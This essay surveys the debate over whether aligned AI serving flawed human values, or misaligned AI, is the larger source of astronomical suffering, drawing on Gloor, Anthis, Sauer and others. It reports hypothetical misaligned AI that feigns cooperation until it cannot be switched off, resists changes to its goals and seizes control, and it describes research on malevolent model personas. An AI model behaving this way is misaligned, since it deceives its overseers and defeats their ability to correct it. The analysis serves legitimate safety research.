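# Whether successful AI alignment makes human values the main source of suffering risk

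## What suffering risks and alignment are, and what the dispute is about

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. The idea comes from people who study the long-term future and thought their field focused too narrowly on human extinction. Even if intelligent life survives, the future can still go very badly for a great many beings. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters because a very capable AI system, or the people who control one, could determine what happens over a large region of space for a very long time.

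AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals someone intends. If alignment fails, the future may follow the goals of misaligned AI. If it succeeds, the future follows what people want, and the things that go wrong mostly have a human origin. People who try to reduce s-risks disagree about where the worst outcomes would come from. Some expect them to come from human indifference or cruelty, carried out by aligned AI, and others from misaligned AI or conflict between AI systems.

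### What counts as a suffering risk

The usual definition of s-risks, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). "Significant" means large relative to expected future suffering, which is the average across all possible futures, weighted by likelihood. The comparison includes only action-relevant suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* explains this as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control, so suffering in a galaxy that nobody can ever reach is excluded, however much there is.

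An event can be an s-risk without being an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an event that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so the future keeps nearly all of its potential, but the event is still an s-risk.

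If s-risks are defined relative to expected suffering, two people can agree on what an event would do but disagree on whether it is an s-risk, because the one who expects more suffering has to set a higher threshold. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) instead uses a fixed threshold, under which the suffering would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming falls short of this, although DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals that people kill for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. The outcomes at issue in the dispute over AI, with trillions of victims or more, would probably meet either threshold.

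Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of somebody's aims. The agents responsible are indifferent to the suffering, or would prefer a painless method but will not pay for it. An economy that trained sentient software with pain signals, because the software learned faster that way, would be an example. In an agential s-risk somebody wants to cause the suffering, as when a dictator with advanced technology torments enemies on a vast scale. A natural s-risk needs no agent at all: wild animals might turn out to starve and sicken on a great many planets. (If people had put the animals there, by making other planets habitable, the s-risk would be incidental.)

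Natural s-risks matter less to the dispute because neither human values nor AI would be their original cause. Baumann also finds them less worrying than the other types, partly because nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere. Incidental and agential s-risks can arise from either human values or misaligned AI. For example, people might run suffering software for profit, and a misaligned AI might run it to do the calculations that its plans require.

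### Why digital minds could make the numbers vast

Most of the very large numbers in this field come from digital minds, which run on computers and might be able to suffer. Raising a human or an animal takes years, food and land, but anyone with enough processors can copy a program in moments. A fast program might also have many more experiences in an hour than a brain does. If people mistook billions or trillions of sentient AI systems for non-sentient ones, the resulting suffering could exceed all that humans have inflicted in history, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025).

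Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how quickly the total welfare capacity of digital minds (their capacity to be better or worse off) would grow, assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040. The median answer was that it would match the capacity of a billion humans five years after the first digital mind appeared, and a trillion humans after ten years. Some of the reasoning behind such answers is based on computing power. If a mind like a human's needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a trillion of them need about 10²⁷, and the world may well have that much computing power when the first digital mind appears, after allowing for more efficient software.

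The answers behind these medians varied widely. The average answer for the billion mark was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never", and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) instead estimated from the likely uses of AI and trends in chip production that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. But Shiller counts systems that look like minds, with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality or general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything.

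People disagree about whether a computer could feel anything. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, report that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, but agree much less about why. Computational functionalists hold that consciousness arises wherever the right computations take place, whatever the hardware, while biological naturalists hold that it arises only in the right kind of living system.

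Klatzmann and Doerig argue that some versions of biological naturalism cannot be tested. Suppose a surgeon replaces part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way. The patient behaves as before and still reports being conscious. A biological naturalist who thinks that living tissue matters in itself may have to say that the patient's experience has changed or disappeared, and no experiment could show it. Another version, which holds that living tissue can process information in ways that computers cannot, can be tested, but its defenders have little evidence so far. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) repeats the philosopher Ned Block's objection to functionalism that if the right computations are enough, then a nation of people who each acted the part of one neuron would, as a whole, feel pain.

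Consciousness would also not guarantee suffering. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether the welfare of such minds would be positive or negative overall, and leaned slightly towards positive. Ordinary surveys of AI risk help little here. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of AI risks, but its scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves. Several experts said that their ratings of that risk reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgment of its importance.

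If digital minds cannot suffer, the largest s-risks shrink whether humans or misaligned AI systems are in charge, because most of the victims in both kinds of scenario are digital minds. Cruelty to humans and neglect of animals would remain. Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer therefore affects how much s-risks matter more than which source of them is larger.

### What an AI system can be aligned to

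What happens if alignment succeeds depends on what the AI is aligned to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour shows that they prefer), informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and knew the facts), interests and values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises writers on alignment for still rarely distinguishing even values from preferences. For s-risks, it is enough to distinguish three targets, each of which would have the AI follow a different moral outlook.

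An AI system might follow the instructions of its operator, which could be a company, a government or a single person. Gabriel points out that even if the system understands the operator's intention perfectly, that intention may be misinformed, or may be to do harm. The system might instead act on the values people actually hold today, which come with blind spots and some malice, since people sometimes want to see others fail in painful ways. Or it might act on the values people would hold if they knew the facts and had thought them through. Gabriel cites David Hume for the view that even full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to others.

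A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company runs a billion digital workers that can suffer, and a training method that causes them severe distress makes them 5% cheaper to run. The company tells an aligned AI system to manage the workforce at the lowest cost.

If the system follows the operator's instructions, it uses the distressing method and saves the 5%. If it acts on people's actual values, the result depends on what people care about. Suppose they dislike cruelty but like low prices, and think of software roughly as they now think of chickens. The system then bans torment that serves no purpose and keeps the distressing method for the jobs where it saves the most money. If the system acts on the values people would hold after reflection, and those people would refuse the saving once they understood what the method does to the workers, it drops the method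 and the company pays the extra 5%. In all three cases, an engineer who checked the system against its own target would find it working correctly.

### Two strategies

A human-directed future is shaped mainly by what some or all humans want, and aligned AI carries it out. An AI-directed future is shaped mainly by the goals of misaligned AI. People who worry more about human-directed futures tend to favour moral and institutional work, such as widening the moral circle (the beings whose interests a person or society takes into account), arguing against the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or looking for political systems in which a minority that cares about powerless beings can win compromises. People who worry more about AI-directed futures tend to favour technical work on AI, including alignment and research on designs that make destructive conflict between AI systems less likely.

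Institutional work can reduce some dangers from AI. Better security at AI laboratories, for example, helps protect against a cruel person gaining control of a powerful system. DiGiovanni also holds that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. Even if alignment were solved, agents with ordinary human values might still cause great suffering to digital minds, and preventing the worst outcomes might take only rough control over some of an AI system's preferences, which could be easier than aligning the system fully.

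### Three meanings of "main source"

The claim that human values are the main source of s-risk can mean three things. The first is that human values are the largest cause in futures where alignment succeeds. The second is that they are the largest cause across all futures, including those where alignment fails. The third is that they are the best target for effort, which also depends on how much an extra year or dollar of work would change.

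A small model shows how far a claim about successful alignment can lie from a claim about the whole. Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds and the future is human-directed. Let H be the expected suffering in a human-directed future and M the expected suffering in an AI-directed one. Total expected suffering is then pH + (1 − p)M, and the part due to human values is:

human share = pH / (pH + (1 − p)M)

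Suppose p = 0.5, H = 10 and M = 100, with H and M in arbitrary units. Human-directed futures contribute 0.5 × 10 = 5 and AI-directed futures contribute 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the human share is 5/55, or about 9%. If alignment succeeds, however, human values account for all of the suffering, because the model includes no other cause in that case. Human values can therefore be the whole problem once AI is aligned, even though misaligned AI is about nine-tenths of the problem overall.

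Human values are the larger source overall when pH is greater than (1 − p)M, which is the same as saying that

H/M > (1 − p)/p

For human values to be the main source of suffering risk when alignment has even odds of success, a human-directed future has to be worse in expectation than an AI-directed one. At p = 0.9 it only has to be more than a ninth as bad, and at p = 0.1 it has to be more than nine times as bad. The human share for some other values is as follows.

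| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is a tenth of M | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| H equals M | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| H is ten times M | 53% | 91% | 99% |

H and M are averages, and a few terrible futures can dominate an average. For example, H would be 10 if there were a 1% chance of 1,000 units of suffering and a 99% chance of none. Someone who thinks that most human-directed futures would be pleasant can therefore still believe that H is large. Both p and H also depend on the target of alignment. An AI system that follows its operator's instructions is probably easier to build than one that acts on the values people would hold after reflection, so aiming only for the first raises p. It may also raise H if the operators are careless or cruel.

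The model also leaves out suffering that has both a human and a technical cause. One case is the near miss, in which alignment almost succeeds and the AI system cares about the things humans care about, but in a distorted or reversed way. Another is a war between AI systems that are each aligned to a different group of people. Adding 20 units of such suffering to the 55 in the example would make the human share 7% if it were counted as technical, or 33% if it were counted as human.

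## The case that human values become the main danger

People who expect the worst suffering to come from human-directed futures reason roughly as follows.

1. An aligned AI system does what the people it serves want.
2. Many people care little about minds that are far away or unlike their own.
3. Advanced AI removes most of the limits on how many such minds people can create and use, and on how long an arrangement lasts.
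4. So if alignment succeeds, people will probably cause or allow suffering on a vast scale, and the main reason will be what they value.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it leaves open whether what people want is good. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes the most obvious bad case, the "bad principal problem", in which an AI system serves an actor who wants to misuse it, so better alignment helps that actor do harm. But the premise also covers people with no ill will, such as a company that wants only to cut the cost of its digital workers.

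The second premise is an empirical claim, supported mainly by how people treat farmed animals. The Center for Reducing Suffering found similar neglect in AI governance, where animals are rarely mentioned, and then usually as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem.

The third premise rests partly on how easily people could copy digital minds. It also rests on the possibility that an AI system could enforce the same arrangement indefinitely, whereas rulers die and the next generation may think differently.

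In a human-directed future, human choices would trivially be the main cause of whatever suffering remained, however little it was. The debatable part of the conclusion is that a great deal would remain.

### How good a human-directed future would be

Jacy Reese Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, argued that the far future is much less promising than people tend to assume, with an expected moral value close to zero and a significant chance of being very bad. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral circles expand, and wrote for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. Many of them put preventing human extinction first, which makes most sense if humanity's future would be very good.

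Much of this pessimism is about minds that few people would think to pity. Anthis's example is a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and has no facial expressions to show distress. Anthis expects the moral circle to keep growing and thinks powerful beings will probably care a lot about their equivalent of elephants. But there is a significant chance that they will never care about the mining program.

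Powerful beings might also use weaker ones in many ways, for example as labourers, experimental subjects, or hostages in a threat against a rival. In some of these cases the suffering itself is useful, since punishment may motivate a workforce better than reward does, and a threat works only if the rival minds what would happen. One reply is that efficient technology will make such suffering unnecessary, as meat grown without animals may end factory farming. Anthis accepts that technology tends to reduce such suffering, and does not expect factory farming to last into the far future, but doubts that efficiency will remove every use. People seem to enjoy power over sentient beings more than power over a barren landscape.

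Someone unsure about all this might still want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide what to do. Anthis regards this argument as circular because it assumes that the descendants will choose well, which is the point in dispute. Hoping to align AI first and sort out human values afterwards has the same problem.

Anthis also argues that few people work on the problem. In early 2018 Anthis knew of only one organisation in the effective altruism community that was explicitly committed to widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future, namely the Sentience Institute, while numerous organisations worked on alignment. This depends heavily on what one counts. The animal charities closest to the cause had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work. These figures are now ten years old, but Anthis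 has a reason to expect the neglect to last: people have a selfish interest in AI that does not kill them, and much less of one in how AI treats other beings. (Anthis guesses that alignment is a little easier to make progress on.)

Anthis's essay only partly addresses the dispute over suffering, because it compares work on values with preventing extinction and deliberately leaves aside the possibility that misaligned AI builds its own civilisation. It supports the claim that a human-directed future could be very bad, but gives little reason to think an AI-directed one would be better. Anthis cited a speculative analysis by Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, which weakly suggested that aligned AI would lead to more expected suffering than misaligned AI. Four years later, Anthis called that comparison extremely unclear.

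*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists six arguments that human expansion into space would be good on balance, six that it would be bad, and eleven that could go either way. One pair of opposing arguments bears directly on digital minds. If beings that can suffer can usually also leave or bargain, they can protect themselves, and the future may go well without much kindness from anyone. But if most of them are small minds that someone else created and has always controlled, they have nothing to bargain with.

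Anthis scored the arguments and combined these scores with other people's in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages are shares of calculations, not probabilities of futures, and Anthis advises taking them with "golf balls of salt". Each total also subtracts suffering from happiness, so a future with a weakly positive total could still contain an s-risk, and the totals give little direct indication of how much suffering to expect.

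In the later essay, Anthis worries that an aligned system might care about nonhuman beings only as far as humans do. A companion note, *Brief Thoughts on the Prioritization of Quality Risks*, describes a long series of objectives between a person's values and a machine's actions: the person's conflicting desires, the results of votes and markets, the data that people give the machine, and the goals that emerge in training. Alignment can mean matching any of these to any other. For example, an AI system that follows what people buy might run farms that the same people would vote to close.

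### Flawed values that nobody can correct

Jonathan Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and David Veldran argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (July 2026) that policymakers have largely overlooked the large-scale suffering AI could cause. They sort the risks, including the danger from human values, into three categories.

| Category | Whose aims shape the outcome | Some of the scenarios |
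|---|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | People who control the AI | Repression by governments; more efficient factory farming; suffering in AI systems as a by-product |
| Uncontrolled misaligned AI | An AI with goals that nobody intended | Exploiting humans as resources; inflicting suffering to force compliance; retaliation |
| Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values | An AI with values that it took from people | Locking in present practices; spreading wild animal suffering; copying lives that contain severe, chronic suffering |

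Leighton and Veldran stress the third category because they think people who discuss AI safety have missed it entirely. Someone who worries only about technical failure would regard such an AI as a success. They argue that society gives too little priority to preventing suffering, so a system faithful to society's present values would preserve and amplify their blind spots, and perhaps make them permanent.

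Suffering as a by-product of other aims appears under all three headings, so the third differs less in the kind of harm than in how hard it is to undo. While people control the AI, a later generation can still change its mind about factory farming or digital workers, but it may not be able to once an uncontrolled system enforces the old values. This helps explain why Leighton and Veldran ask for responsible human control as well as more compassionate values. Control alone would leave the same flawed values in charge for the time being and only keep open the option of improving them.

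The scheme also covers much more than s-risks. Its first category includes addictive products and intrusive monitoring of workers, which are serious but fall far short of both thresholds for an s-risk. The case for vast suffering depends on the few items that AI could multiply almost without limit, mainly digital minds and animals.

### Whether alignment could do more harm than good

Andrew Sauer goes much further in *The case against AI alignment*, a post on the LessWrong forum. Sauer accepts that misaligned AI would probably kill all humans and perhaps all other life, but still opposes any attempt to align AI with human values.

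The argument is that an indifferent AI system kills people because it can use their atoms, whereas one that serves human purposes may have a reason to keep them alive. Torture is limited today because a victim who suffers too much dies. Copying minds into computers would remove this limit, and someone could then create trillions of victims and alter them so that they never got used to the pain. Sauer thinks that almost everyone would like to see somebody suffer, and that whoever controls the AI will at least be willing to excuse somebody's suffering.

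Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to align AI to the values people would hold after reflection, but Sauer expects that most people's values would still allow for cruelty. On Sauer's view, the least horrible plausible future is one in which an AI turns everything into paperclips.

Human values can be the largest source of expected suffering even if better alignment reduces the total. Suppose total expected suffering is pH + (1 − p)M, where p is the chance of alignment, H is the expected suffering in a human-directed future and M is the expected suffering in an AI-directed one. Raising p increases the total only if H is greater than M. If p = 0.9, H = 5 and M = 10, human-directed futures contribute 4.5 units and AI-directed futures 1, so human values account for 82% of the total. Raising p to 0.95 still reduces the total from 5.5 to 5.25.

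Sauer needs M to be small, and considers the objection that a misaligned AI might also find it useful to run programs that suffer. Sauer replies in part that an aligned AI would then run them too, since most people do not even care about animals. But the two futures are equally bad in this respect only if people never pay for a painless alternative. If they sometimes do, the human-directed future contains less of this kind of suffering, and Sauer has to show that deliberate cruelty would add more suffering than is avoided this way. Sauer also doubts that such programs would be useful at all, because a mind that suffers has a reason to work against the system that runs it.

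Several commenters replied that aligning AI to "human values" meant building an AI that reduces suffering and does what wiser versions of ourselves would endorse, not one that copies people's hatreds. Some also thought extreme cruelty is much rarer than Sauer suggests. Sauer answered that a few cruel people can do great harm if everyone else is apathetic, and gave the example of slaveowners who abused their slaves.

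*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) opposes aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, on the grounds that evolution fitted human values to short-term survival and the cohesion of small tribes. The paper seems right about what alignment researchers should aim for, but it is less reassuring about who will choose the aim. A technique that can make an AI system follow humanity's considered ideals can probably also make it follow a dictator's orders.

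### Whether AI would inherit its makers' faults

One commenter on Anthis's 2018 essay objected that AI need not inherit every moral fault of its makers, a point that also applies to milder versions of the view. Designers who care nothing for animals might still give a system a method of learning values that is good enough to keep it from repeating their mistake. Designers with a very wide moral circle might be selfish, mistaken about something else, or caught in an arms race that leads to disaster anyway. The commenter compared the opposite assumption to a doctrine of "immaculate conception", in which only people without sin could build an AI that does not err.

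Anthis answered that the problem could arise even if designers don't oppose a wider moral circle, because they might fail to build one in or to choose a method that leads to one. Anthis also doubts that processes of reflection reliably end with a wide moral circle, since people's starting values may heavily influence the result. Another commenter gave the example of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes AI that satisfies human preferences and counts animals' interests to the extent that humans care about them. Such a system would share human indifference to animals by design.

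Anthis's case depends on the moral circle making a substantial difference to what aligned AI does. The objection shows that widening the circle is not enough to prevent disaster, but that is compatible with the difference being substantial. If a method for learning values could reliably correct flaws in the values of the people it learned from, the difference would be small and the case would be much weaker.

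### What would have to be true

The view also assumes that bargaining would not overcome indifference. A small group that cares about digital minds might be able to trade for their protection. Suppose that painless methods would take 5% of the world's resources. A group that owned 10% could cover this with half of its resources, while a group that owned 1% could cover at most a fifth of it. One commenter on the 2018 essay argued that it may matter little whether a tenth of people or all of them have a wide moral circle. Tomasik replied that this depends on how many resources the protection takes and how strongly the group cares, and that support for more unusual minds might be nearer 1%. The danger is therefore greatest when protection takes many resources or when those who care have little to trade.

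It also matters when values become hard to change. If people can go on revising what AI systems do for centuries, today's neglect may be a passing phase, as earlier kinds of neglect have been. If AI fixes the values of whoever is in charge in its first decades, a great deal depends on who they are and how much they care by then. Anthis points out that spaceships could have a similar effect if they travel too fast for later generations to catch up and change their instructions.

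Finally, someone who expects alignment to fail can accept all three premises and still think misaligned AI is the larger danger, unless they also believe, like Sauer, that misaligned AI would cause very little suffering.

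## The case that misaligned AI remains the main danger

Sauer doubts that misaligned AI would have much use for minds that can suffer, and prefers it partly for that reason. Lukas Gloor, who worked at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), thinks it might have many uses for them. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Gloor argued that an AI with no preference against suffering would create suffering minds for "even the slightest benefit" to its objectives.

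The suffering caused by a misaligned AI would come from what it built to pursue its goal, such as workers, factories, supercomputers and the machinery for settling other planets. The AI would not be cruel, and its goal might have nothing to do with minds.

Suppose a program that sometimes suffers does a job with g fewer units of resources than the best painless program, and whoever is in charge would use up to w extra units to avoid the suffering. They will use the painful program if g > w. An AI with no concern for suffering has w = 0, so it will use the painful program even if that saves only a thousandth of a percent. If the painless program uses fewer resources, g is negative and even an indifferent AI will choose it. Gloor's case therefore needs painful designs to be more efficient in at least some jobs, though a slight advantage is enough.

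### Suffering as a by-product of work and research

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so a very capable AI has a reason to expand into space. Expansion would take a huge workforce. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) mentions robot overseers, robot scientists and smaller agents inside larger control systems. These workers would have to learn and to avoid damage. Animals do both with the help of pain, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) suggests that evolution may have produced pain because it was the simplest solution.

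Sotala and Gloor also explain why the AI might never come to care about its workers. Humans evolved empathy under conditions that may not apply to an AI that rules alone and gains nothing from empathy. More speculatively, they draw on a hypothesis from psychology that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while positive ones lead people to play, explore, and build up skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for the specific responses but little use for workers who built up resources of their own. Its workers would then feel fear and distress but hardly any joy.

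The argument's weakest step is the one from evolution to engineering. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), another essay by Gloor, argues that AI could far surpass the human brain partly because evolution can only modify what already exists and so gets stuck on designs that are only locally good. But if evolution's designs are that limited, a better engineer might leave out pain. Gloor accepts that it is unclear whether workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. The amount of suffering also depends on how simple a suffering mind can be. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as some philosophers think, few of the AI's programs may have one.

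Research is another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate people in detail to study their psychology, and delete them afterwards. It might also rerun the evolution of life many times to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to want. A faithful rerun would repeat millions of years of wild animals starving and being eaten, possibly in many copies at once. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

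Nobody knows whether these simulations would be detailed enough to contain minds. More detailed simulations use more computing power, so even an indifferent AI would have a reason to use the least detailed one that could answer its question. Saving resources may therefore reduce suffering in simulations, though it may increase suffering among the workers.

How much suffering a misaligned AI causes may depend on how demanding its goal is. The standard example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, has a reason to keep research to a minimum because the matter in its computers could be made into paperclips instead. Gloor compares it with an AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip, an idea from Carl Shulman. This second AI could spend nearly everything it controls on defence, research and simulations. If the first AI used 1% of its resources for these purposes and the second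 used 90%, the second would have ninety times as much room for suffering programs. Sauer's preferred future, in which everything becomes paperclips, would then be one of the milder alignment failures.

Gloor expects a future under misaligned AI to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering, because so much activity would be going on. If happiness can make up for suffering, such a future is less bad, but it contains just as much suffering.

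### Why nobody could correct the mistake later

People often discover a technology's flaws by using it, and then fix them. In a 2016 essay on priorities, Gloor argues that this might not work with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything), because the AI would judge any proposed change to its goals by its existing goals.

Gloor gives the example of an AI built to minimise spam email. It might understand that its makers never wanted it to seize the planet, and still do so because people who are alive and free might send spam. It would also see that its makers might switch it off, which gives it a reason to seem cooperative until they no longer can.

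A misaligned AI with a modest goal might still spread widely. If it were 99.99% certain of having achieved its goal, it could use a galaxy's worth of computers to reach 99.991%. Gloor expects most AI systems to work like this unless their designers deliberately limit their impact. Such a system might stay in control for millions or billions of years, with its workers and simulations running throughout. Gloor therefore expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return, rather than from choices people make after careful reflection.

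Permanence makes misaligned AI worse, but it also applies to the scenario Leighton and Veldran stress, in which an uncontrolled AI faithfully preserves flawed human values. Either mistake would be permanent, so permanence alone does not show which danger is larger.

### How aligned AI could be a cure

Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could both cause and prevent suffering on the largest scale. Gloor describes a "compassionate" AI, meaning one whose goals include concern for suffering, whether or not the AI itself feels anything. It might still run simulations and use programs that could be sentient, but its simulations would be fewer or less detailed. It would also accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happy most of the time.

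In a footnote to the 2016 paper on AI safety, Gloor considered an AI that wants to create as many happy minds as possible but also cooperates with people who want to reduce suffering. Gloor guessed that it might avoid most of the suffering that arises as a by-product by giving up no more than about 15% of the happy minds it could have made. If this guess is roughly right, even fairly weak concern for suffering would prevent most of it.

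An aligned superintelligence might also end suffering that nobody wanted. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's scenario of an economy in which most minds are copies of human brains that run on computers and work constantly. If anxious copies turned out to be more productive, a firm that treated its workers kindly would lose business to one that did not. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on happy workers also being the productive ones. An agency powerful enough to set the rules for everyone could stop this competition. This would be a substantial benefit beyond preventing AI from going wrong, although it requires somebody to hold that much power.

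But alignment helps only if the AI's values include concern for the minds in question. Sotala and Gloor think alignment work would probably help because most people's values oppose suffering on a vast scale. One way they say suffering programs might arise is that alignment fails and leaves the AI indifferent. In two other cases they describe, the AI does what its makers intended. In one, its makers told it to care only about humans or human-like minds. In the other, it sincerely wants the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering. By one estimate they cite, each second of delay in settling space means 10¹⁴ fewer potential lives, so this AI might use suffering robots rather than wait for painless ones.

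### Gloor's verdict on alignment work

Gloor thinks alignment work might make some s-risks more likely, and marks these in red on a map of possible futures in the 2018 essay. The map starts from civilisation today and branches according to whether AI takes control, whether a single system ends up in charge, and whether its makers succeed in giving it the values they want. The branches end in extinction, utopia or various kinds of s-risk. Gloor warns readers not to treat the map as a forecast, since it concentrates on what could go wrong.

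"Aligned-ish AI" is Gloor's term for the outcomes that alignment work makes more likely. These include the good futures that researchers are aiming for, but also near misses, where alignment almost works, and threats against an AI that cares about people. They also include cases where the AI's makers are hateful, or settle too early on a definition of suffering that leaves out, say, insect-like digital minds. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but Gloor thinks an aligned AI is more likely to create sources of suffering that nobody notices, because people like creating minds, for example as characters in virtual games or animals in simulated nature.

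Gloor thinks that the vast majority of flawed outcomes contain no more suffering than a typical future under misaligned AI, but that a few could be much worse. The invented figures below illustrate why these few matter so much. They assume that misaligned AI causes 100 units of suffering, and the percentages are the chances of each outcome if alignment work produces an aligned-ish AI instead.

| Outcome | Suffering | Ordinary alignment work | Work that also guards against the worst failures |
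|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | 10 | 60% | 60% |
| Flawed, but no worse than misaligned AI | 100 | 39% | 39.9% |
| Flawed and exceptionally bad | 5,500 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average suffering | | 100 | 51.4 |

Ordinary alignment work leaves expected suffering unchanged here, even though it succeeds in most cases and does real harm in only one in a hundred. Reducing the rate of harm to one in a thousand cuts expected suffering almost in half.

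Gloor concludes that, for people whose main concern is preventing bad outcomes, alignment work is "roughly neutral or slightly positive" if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they are careful to avoid them. For Gloor, such care includes building systems that let people correct them, and not trying to write a complete account of human values into early designs. Gloor had already suggested in 2016 that the overall effect of AI safety work might matter less than finding the parts of it that prevent the worst outcomes.

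Others who want to reduce suffering have disputed Gloor's priorities. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, answered Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph.

### What people in charge would have to pay

The more people would pay for painless designs, the less suffering of this kind a human-directed future would contain. Suppose that in many jobs the painless design costs more than the painful one, with the extra cost spread evenly between 0 and 20%. An indifferent AI would use the painful design for all of these jobs. People willing to pay up to 15% more would use it for a quarter of them, and people willing to pay only 5% more would still use it for three-quarters.

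The number of minds matters too. If people would pay 15% but ran four times as many minds in these jobs as the AI would, both futures would contain the same amount of suffering. Gloor's point that people like creating minds is therefore a problem for the view.

Sotala and Gloor mention West's view that people who allow cruelty are "not evil, just lazy", which supports the hope, already raised against Anthis, that efficient technology will end such suffering. Even if West is right, this gives no reason to expect less of this suffering under human control than under an indifferent AI, which would also switch to the cheapest method. The outcomes would differ only if the painful method stayed slightly cheaper and people cared enough to pay the difference.

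Sotala and Gloor expect an indifferent AI's workers to suffer far more than the population of an advanced human civilisation, where people have an interest in helping their fellow humans. But people may not care even a little about software, such as a program that manages a warehouse. The people in charge would also need to know which programs suffer before they would pay to prevent it.

Suppose people care enough to reduce suffering to a quarter of what it would be under misaligned AI, and the two futures are otherwise equally bad. Human values would then be the main source of suffering risk only if alignment had more than an 80% chance of success. If people did nothing to reduce suffering, the threshold would fall to 50%, and it would be lower still if they created more minds than the AI would. Deliberate cruelty by people would also lower the threshold, while deliberate cruelty by AI would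 raise it.

### How the Center on Long-Term Risk's emphasis has shifted

The Center on Long-Term Risk still concentrates on AI, but it is now "primarily concerned with threat models involving the deliberate creation of suffering", according to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*. Its earlier experimental work was mainly about suffering that results from conflict, and it now also studies spite, sadism and a desire to punish. If AI ends up misaligned, the group would rather it were indifferent than malicious. An indifferent AI, which was Gloor's main worry in 2016, would still be a bad outcome.

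One reason to think misaligned AI remains the main danger is that AI has changed. In 2016 Gloor thought a misaligned AI's goals would probably have no direct connection with sentient beings unless its design imitated the brain. Today's language models learn from large amounts of human writing and seem to pick up human-like traits from it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* notes that powerful people with malicious traits can cause great suffering, and argues that powerful AI with similar traits could produce outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything valuable. The center's staff acknowledge they are betting that future systems will resemble current ones. If they are right, some of the cruelty in a future directed by AI may come from humans through the training data.

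The Center on Long-Term Risk has continued in this direction. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group decided to narrow its experimental work to malevolent personas, which are sets of harmful traits that a model shows together. Its other main project is to find ways for AI systems to bargain without leaving any party worse off. The group also shares Gloor's caution about good intentions, since Taylor (2025) reported in *Summer Update 2025* that many intuitive approaches to reducing s-risks backfire.

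These priorities are only weak evidence that human values are the smaller danger. The agenda compares malicious AI with indifferent AI, not with indifferent or cruel people. The group chose language-model personas partly because researchers can study them now. The agenda also reports that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

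## The case that neither danger can be ranked first

Anthis and Gloor each argued that one kind of future could contain vast suffering, but neither put figures on both kinds. Brian Tomasik did in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, and the two figures were almost equal. The paper compares a "rogue AI", which nobody controls, with a "human-inspired AI", which pursues what some group of people wants. The second category includes AI controlled by evil people, because progress on controlling AI makes that outcome more likely too.

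Tomasik calls the numbers "made-up". They are in arbitrary units, with suffering negative and prevented suffering positive. The essay dates from May 2014, and its publisher, the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists the last update as January 2019.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
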